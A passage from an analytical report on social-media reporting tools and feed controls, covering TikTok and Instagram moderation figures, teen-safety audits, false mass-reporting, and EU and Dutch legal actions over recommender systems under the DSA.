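| Share of those automated decisions later confirmed as accurate | 97.6% | Mobile Marketing Reads |

TikTok responds quickly, and user reports seem to start very few removals, at most 3.7% of those for hate speech. The other 96.3% happen before any report. That figure covers only removed items, so it doesn't show how much of all hate speech TikTok finds by itself. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful items. Software removes 500, moderators remove 19 more after reports, and 481 stay up. The share of removals made before any report is still 96.3% (500 of 519), although software removed only half of the hateful items.

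TikTok made about 105 million automated decisions in six months and reported that 97.6% of them were right. If the other 2.4% were wrong, that is about 2.5 million mistakes. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on how TikTok checks its decisions. If it counted a removal as a mistake only after a successful appeal, it would miss every mistake that nobody challenged.

The removal totals are also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported only 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, but the later total includes comments for the first time. TikTok received 82 reports in that half-year from trusted flaggers, the expert organisations whose notices platforms must handle first under the DSA.

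Fewer people now check the software's work. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, or about one for every 50,000 monthly users, down from 6,354 moderators in October 2024.

None of these figures is an action rate, the share of reports that lead the platform to act. Fairplay cites older Meta estimates that come closer. Fewer than 1% of people who had a harmful experience on Instagram reported it, and only 2% of those who did got help, which is fewer than two people helped for every 10,000 with a harmful experience. Even if every report had been reviewed correctly, fewer than one in 100 would have been helped, because the rest never reported the experience.

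### Why few reports lead to action

A low action rate can mean that users report items that break no rule, that moderators miss real violations, or both. For example, if a platform acts on 100 of 1,000 reports, perhaps only 100 of the reported items broke a rule and moderators recognised them all, or perhaps 400 did and moderators recognised a quarter of them.

A platform that has rejected 900 reports could check those decisions by asking experienced reviewers to re-examine a random sample of 90. They should find no violations if every rejection was correct, and about 30 if a third of the rejections were wrong. Appeals are a poor substitute for this check, because most people whose reports are rejected probably never appeal.

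A falling action rate could also be a sign that the software has improved. If the software removes obvious violations before anybody sees them, users are left to report the borderline cases, and moderators will reject more of those reports.

Sometimes the report is accurate and the review is careful, but the moderator lacks the context to recognise the abuse. Fairplay cites a review of comments and other content that users had reported for bullying. More than 90% of it violated no policy, and in half of the most severe cases it looked harmless or even positive to the reviewer. A comment such as "nice shoes" can be part of months of abuse that only the people involved would recognise. The knowledge required by Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access is then split between the victim, who knows what the comment means, and the moderator, who knows the rules. Most report forms do little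 to combine what they know.

Reports can also fail because the platform's rules are flawed. Arturo Béjar, a former consultant to Instagram's well-being team, became concerned about reporting after his 14-year-old daughter reported a man's sexual comment about her body on her videos about restoring old cars. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted by the Children's Advocacy Institute, Instagram replied a few days later that the comment did not violate its guidelines. Statistics would count this as an unsuccessful report, though it is hard to see what she could have done better.

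### Tests of the reporting tools

Béjar later helped test Instagram's protections for teenagers, and Fairplay's report draws on that work. He ran a first round of tests in March 2025 and a second in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and hostile strangers, tried 47 of the 53 safety features Meta had announced, and recorded the screens. They rated 30 features red, meaning they were no longer available or a user could get around them within three minutes. They rated nine yellow and eight green.

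Most of these features had nothing to do with reporting, but the team found that a prompt to report an account after blocking it, which Meta had announced in 2022, appeared only in some chats. Users could choose "Unwanted Contact" when reporting posts but not when reporting messages or profiles, where a teenager would need it most. To report an account as belonging to a child under 13, a user had to go through seven steps, move to a separate web page and enter the account's details again. Users could not report messages that disappear after viewing once they were gone, and Instagram encouraged the test accounts to turn these messages on.

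Meta called the study misleading, according to South China Morning Post's *Many of Instagram's teen-safety tools 'simply are not working', study finds* (2025), and its findings erroneous, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*. The scoring was strict. A feature that worked but that users had to switch on could score no better than yellow, and features that Meta had withdrawn counted as red. The result of eight out of 47 is therefore a better measure of Meta's announcements than of how well a typical teenager is protected. The findings on reporting are less open to this objection, since anyone with an account can count the steps or look for a missing category.

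The Children's Advocacy Institute examined report menus the same summer to see whether platforms complied with two California laws on reporting child abuse material and cyberbullying. On Instagram, sending the special report about abuse images took five clicks. The link, in small print below the ordinary categories, led to a form that told users to paste the address of the post, although a link was already filled in. The form also described the material as "nudes", a word that many victims of abuse would not use for what happened to them.

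A count of clicks can't establish the institute's conclusion that the platforms designed these obstacles deliberately. The institute submitted no reports, to avoid making false ones, so its test doesn't show what Meta does with reports. It is also uncertain whether the extra steps put people off. In Ofcom's trial of report buttons, nearly everyone who started a report finished it, but they used a short form on a mock platform and had nothing at stake.

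The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* describes a later, larger audit, in which researchers from New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They found 51 of them broken, buried in settings or missing. The tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports that the companies largely disputed the results. The failure rate of about 60% is for all kinds of protections, not report buttons alone.

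### The Commission's case against Meta

EU regulators have raised similar complaints about Meta's forms. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission said on 24 October that, in its preliminary view, Meta had broken the DSA's rules by not giving Facebook and Instagram users a simple way to report illegal content or an effective way to challenge moderation decisions. The finding against TikTok was about researchers' access to data.

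The European Commission objected that Meta's forms imposed unnecessary steps and additional demands on users, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. The Commission also found "dark patterns", designs that mislead or discourage people. It concluded that Meta's tools for flagging and removing illegal content "may be ineffective", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. Meta denies that it broke the law.

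Under EU law, a platform is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but a sufficiently clear notice counts as knowledge. This gives companies a reason to make reporting difficult, since an unfinished notice creates no liability. The Commission's position reduces that incentive. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* reports that platforms with ineffective reporting tools may lose their exemption from liability if they fail to act after learning of illegal content.

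The finding was preliminary. When the Commission announced it, the proceedings were still open and Meta could still examine the file and reply in writing, according to CADE's *EU Commission finds Meta and TikTok may have breached transparency rules*. The Commission issued further preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, but they concern features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, not reporting (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

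### False reports

Making reports easier to send also helps people who want to silence others. Crawford and Gillespie describe "Operation Smackdown", a group of bloggers who began organising their readers in 2007 to report pro-Muslim videos on YouTube as promoting terrorism. They published step-by-step instructions and lists of targets, and celebrated each removal. In 2012, critics accused a conservative group of organising reports against pro-gay groups on Facebook. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because gay-rights activists were reporting its members' posts.

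The following year, Twitter added a button for reporting individual tweets after the campaigner Caroline Criado-Perez received many rape threats. Within weeks, white supremacists were using it to shut down the accounts of feminists.

These examples are more than ten years old, and they show that organised reporting happens but not how common it is. Its scale is hard to measure because coordinated reports can be honest and false reports can come from people acting alone. A hundred reports from people who object to a racist video look much like a hundred reports from people a blogger has sent to attack it.

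TikTok's hate-speech figures allow a rough check on one tactic, sending many reports about the same item. With 56,549 reports about 30,128 items, at most 47% of the reports repeated an earlier one, and many of those were presumably genuine. But a few items could have received thousands of reports even though the average was about two. A campaign could also report each of a creator's 500 videos once without adding any repeats.

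Each new review of a reported video is another chance for a mistake, so the number of reports can affect the outcome even though the video either breaks a rule or doesn't. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 2% of the acceptable videos they review, and that each review is independent. An acceptable video then has a 2% chance of being removed after one review and a 64% chance after 50. Platforms can avoid this by reviewing an item once and applying the result to later reports, unless a report contains new information.

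The DSA provides some protection against false reports. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. Someone whose video is removed because of false reports also gets an explanation and can appeal, although the video may stay down in the meantime. Platforms have to publish the number of suspensions, which shows how often they catch repeat offenders. That number would not include a campaign in which a thousand people each send one false report.

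## What regulators and courts have found about user controls

The DSA also sets rules for the feed itself. Since October 2025, a Dutch court and the European Commission have applied them to the controls on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Unlike outside researchers, the Commission can demand a company's internal data, and a court can order a company to change its app and penalise it for delay.

### What the law requires

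Article 27 of the DSA requires a platform's terms and conditions to explain the main criteria its recommender system uses. If the platform offers several versions of a feed, it must let users switch between them at any time, with a control they can reach directly and easily from the feed. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version without profiling, which here means using personal data to predict what someone will want to see. A list of posts from followed accounts in date order would qualify.

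These two articles give users a choice, while Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including through recommender systems, and to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Isola (2026) writes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that a measure against harmful sequences of videos is effective if users see such sequences less often and for less time. A company could therefore offer a flawless switch under Article 38 and still break Article 35 if hardly anyone used it and the company did nothing else.

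None of these articles mentions a "Not interested" button. In Britain, however, Ofcom's codes for protecting children, which took effect in July 2025 under the Online Safety Act, recommend that large services with certain risks let children give negative feedback on recommended content. Companies may choose other measures that also meet their legal duties. Ofcom's own trial with children suggests that how much the feedback option helps will depend partly on where companies put it.

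### TikTok's time limits

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok's time-management tools did not seem to help people reduce their use, because they were easy to dismiss and added little friction. It said parental controls might not work either, because parents need extra time and skill to set them up. It also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

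The investigators drew on TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to their questions, published research and interviews with experts. No outside audit has had this much access. But the announcement gives no figures, such as how many people dismiss a prompt or how many minutes the prompts save, so nobody else can check how strong the evidence is.

TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to The Journal, and promised to challenge them by every available means. The company also said, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, that teenagers cannot escape a limit set by a parent by logging out or switching accounts. That protects families who have set a limit, but the Commission doubted whether enough parents would set one.

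Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024 and blacked out parts of its complaint, but reporters could still read the hidden text (Texas Public Radio, 2024). Some of it concerns a prompt that appears by default after a teenager has used TikTok for 60 minutes in a day. In a TikTok experiment, the prompt cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) gives the same figures, but both reports took them from the complaint.

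A fall of a minute and a half is about 1.4%. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits that most participants could not override immediately cut social media use by about 16%. The comparison is rough because the people and apps were different, but it is consistent with the Commission's complaint that TikTok's prompts are too easy to dismiss.

A small average effect can also include a larger effect on a few people. If one teenager in 20 used TikTok for 30 minutes less and the others ignored the prompt, the average would fall by a minute and a half. The prompt would then be worth keeping for those teenagers, although it would do little about heavy use in general. The news reports don't cover how the effect varied, how long the experiment lasted or whether teenagers moved to other apps.

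According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Boise State Public Radio (2024) quotes a TikTok project manager as writing, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. The limit in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced participants' use by more than that.

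Kentucky's lawyers chose these passages to support their case. The news reports quote only one of the three measures, and a project manager's remark may not describe the whole company's aim. Companies also routinely set thresholds for reviewing changes that reduce use, so the 10% rule alone does not necessarily show bad faith. The rule is harder to explain for a tool whose apparent purpose was to reduce use, and Kentucky says TikTok did nothing to strengthen the tool after the experiment. If the complaint reports the experimental result correctly, that result is better evidence than the quotations, because its meaning depends little on context.

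In September 2026, TikTok agreed in a legal settlement to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Gulf News' *EU warns TikTok to revamp 'For You' feed over harmful algorithm risks*. If teenagers can dismiss the new limits as easily as the old prompt, the limits will probably make little difference, judging by Kentucky's figures.

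### TikTok's "Not interested" button

On 6 November, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding on TikTok's ranking itself. The more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. An official told Politico that this was the first time the Commission had directly examined recommender systems based on engagement, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). A second official said the case concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there.

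According to the Commission, TikTok's attempts to mix in other subjects don't stop similar videos from appearing frequently. It also said that pressing "Not interested" "may not be enough to change the content feed", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. The stated reason, according to SCL, is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to people's express choices to see less of something.

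This seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' audit, in which the button worked well against cooking videos, but the audit's accounts marked every cooking video, which hardly anyone does. Suppose a system counts one "Not interested" press as heavily as ten completed views, and a woman watches 30 dieting videos to the end in a week and marks two of them. Her 30 views outweigh her two presses, which count as 20. If she had marked all 30 videos, her presses would have counted as 300. A press can therefore count for much more than a view while viewing time still determines most people's feeds.

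The disagreement may have other causes. TikTok may handle cooking videos differently from videos about mental health or body image, which the audit did not test, or the Commission may be mistaken. TikTok could help settle this by publishing how ordinary users' feeds change after they press the button, separately for each kind of video. The Commission may already have this data but has not published any.

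According to Boston 25 News, TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". In its statement, TikTok does not specify which findings it considers wrong or how much effect pressing a button has.

In its risk assessment for 2025, TikTok concedes part of the problem, as Isola shows. It accepts that seeing many similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm people even if every video follows the rules. Its main remedy is a set of "dispersion models" that break up runs of such videos, but TikTok doesn't specify in the assessment how many similar videos in a row are too many. It rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

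To support the lower rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals have little to do with runs of permitted videos. Isola also objects that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them rather than by their effect. Adoption is a reasonable measure of whether people can find a tool, but not of whether the tool works.

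### The feed that almost nobody chooses

The DSA lets users avoid personalised ranking, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation, according to an EU official cited by outlets including Világgazdaság. If that share applies to TikTok's 189 million monthly users in the EU, about 380,000 people use that feed. It is unclear from the reports whether the official counted everyone who had ever tried the option or only those using it at a particular time.

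A low figure like this one can mean that people want personalised feeds, as critics of regulation could argue, but it can also mean that people can't find the option or that the app undid their choice. Many people probably do want personalised feeds, especially on TikTok, which they open to see videos from strangers. All three people in Li and colleagues' interviews who had turned off personalisation turned it back on.

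In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research into how often people switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling, give explicit feedback or change other recommendation settings, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). The Commission had access to company records but evidently still needed this research.

### The Dutch case about Facebook and Instagram

Meta offered a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps returned to the profiled feed after a user closed them. In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta's Irish company in Amsterdam under an urgent procedure, because the Netherlands was to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October.

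On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. The judge reasoned that moving from one part of an app to another is not a decision to return to a profiled feed. According to the ruling, as Fabbri quotes it, making people choose again each time they opened the app led to "choice fatigue" and reduced their autonomy.

The court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice of feed when the user moved around the app or closed and reopened it. Meta also had to make the choice directly and easily accessible where it was hard to find, including the home page of Instagram's Android app and the Reels sections of both services. If Meta did not fully comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

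Meta said that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should expire after the election. Fabbri considers these arguments inconsistent and reads them as a sign that Meta never meant to comply. That reading goes too far, since lawyers often make alternative arguments in case one fails. Meta's estimate did turn out to be much too high. A higher court suspended enforcement until 31 December, and Meta told the court that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because of technical problems.

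By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still disagreed and planned to contest the finding in full proceedings, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). The judgment of 10 March therefore dealt mainly with whether the case was urgent and how large the penalty should be. The judges upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, where Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. They raised it partly because Meta would have reached the old limit after only 50 days of delay, at €100,000 a day. The new limit covers 100 days.

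The judges also rejected part of Bits of Freedom's case. On Instagram's iPhone app, users tap a small downward arrow next to the words "For You" to choose a feed. Bits of Freedom thought this was too obscure, but the judges found it plausible that users would recognise a common symbol for a menu. Nobody seems to have tested this with users for the case. In Hsu and colleagues' study of Facebook settings, people often failed to find what they were looking for, so a short test would have been better evidence than the judges' impression. Bits of Freedom also complained that the unprofiled feed lacked important functions, but it had not asked the court for an order on this.

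Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta obeyed. In the group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), a policy adviser describes how it repeatedly tested the apps with help from users and experts. Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different designs to different groups of users, so the testers often couldn't tell whether an old screen was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order. By 26 August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta appeared to comply with everything. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands.

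Still, this is the clearest result anyone has obtained in court about a user control. A switch has a definite setting, so a judge can order a company to preserve the user's choice, and volunteers can check whether it does. A "Not interested" request is much harder to enforce because a judge would first have to decide how similar a later video must be to the rejected one, how many such videos are too many, and whether watching one cancels the request.

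### Who would have to act

The remedies vary in how much users must still do themselves. The table compares the two Dutch orders with the changes the Commission has suggested to TikTok.

| Remedy | Who ordered or suggested it | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A feed choice that lasts | Amsterdam court, October 2025 | Choose once |
| A feed choice that is easy to reach | Amsterdam court, October 2025 | Find it and choose |
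| User controls that are easier to find and use | Commission, November 2026 | Use them |
| More weight on explicit preferences | Commission, November 2026 | Keep expressing preferences |
| No use of viewing time to recommend videos | Commission, November 2026 | Nothing |
| Regular tests of the algorithm | Commission, November 2026 | Nothing |
| Effective screen-time breaks, including at night | Commission, February 2026 | Stop when the break comes, unless the app enforces it |
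| Disabling infinite scroll "over time" | Commission, February 2026 | Nothing |

The Dutch orders strengthen user control but don't change the profiled feed for people who stay in it. The Commission's suggestions go further because several would change the feed even for people who never adjust a setting. Those people matter most if the Commission is right about the harm, since someone absorbed in videos about sadness late at night is unlikely to open a menu and object to them.

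Turning off viewing time as a signal would have the largest effect, and the one that is hardest to predict. The system would no longer count time spent watching in horror as interest. But it also uses viewing time to detect quick swipes, and many of the people Li and colleagues interviewed swiped deliberately to influence their feeds. If TikTok ignored viewing time completely, users would lose their easiest way to object. TikTok could ignore long views and still count quick skips against a video, but it is unclear from the published summaries of the findings whether this would satisfy the Commission.

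The system would also have to rely more on likes, follows, shares and "Not interested", which are much rarer than views. A feed based mainly on these signals would adapt more slowly and depend more on people who press buttons often. It also might not get someone out of a rabbit hole, because likes are among the signals that, according to the Commission, lead people into one. For example, a girl who likes every weight-loss video would still be shown more of them.

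In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, a commentary that draws on Amnesty International's research, Dittmer (2026) wants regulators to make platforms safe by default instead of leaving safety hidden in user options. She proposes feeds based on preferences users have expressly stated, an end to infinite scroll and autoplay, and binding standards that companies must prove they meet. She argues that regulators currently have to prove that a company broke the law without having first set clear standards.

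She is right that the company should carry the burden of proof, because it holds the data. Her proposal for the feed is less complete, since most people state few preferences and the company would have to decide what to show them. A default of varied videos with a limit on sensitive subjects might protect them, but somebody would have to set that limit, and a person recovering from an eating disorder may need to see no videos on the subject at all. She would still need her own control that works after one press.

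The regular tests the Commission suggested could show whether pressing "Not interested" reduces similar videos. Whoever runs them could count the dieting videos people see in the month after marking one "Not interested", and compare that with the count for similar people whose presses TikTok temporarily ignored. Ignoring the presses of people at risk would wrongly withhold protection from them, so the comparison should use harmless subjects unless safer methods can test sensitive ones. The published suggestion doesn't specify who should be able to intervene after a bad result, which Article 14 of the AI Act does address, though that article doesn't cover video feeds.

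As of mid-November 2026, TikTok had not yet formally replied to the findings. It may inspect the Commission's file, and a board of national regulators will give its opinion. The Commission opened the proceedings in February 2024, according to IT-Online, and they have not yet led to a fine. If the Commission confirms its views, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

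TikTok could also avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission accepts, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*. Respekt's *TikTok vede uživatele do králičích nor smutku, říká Evropská komise* reports that a separate part of the proceedings, on advertising transparency, ended with binding commitments in December 2025. An official told Politico that "Not interested" must have a real effect, and that the system should not return to its old recommendations afterwards. Any commitment about the button would need to specify how TikTok measures that effect. If TikTok had to report only how many people press the button, it could show progress by moving it out of the menu, whereas reducing the number of unwanted videos people see after pressing it would probably require changing the ranking as well.
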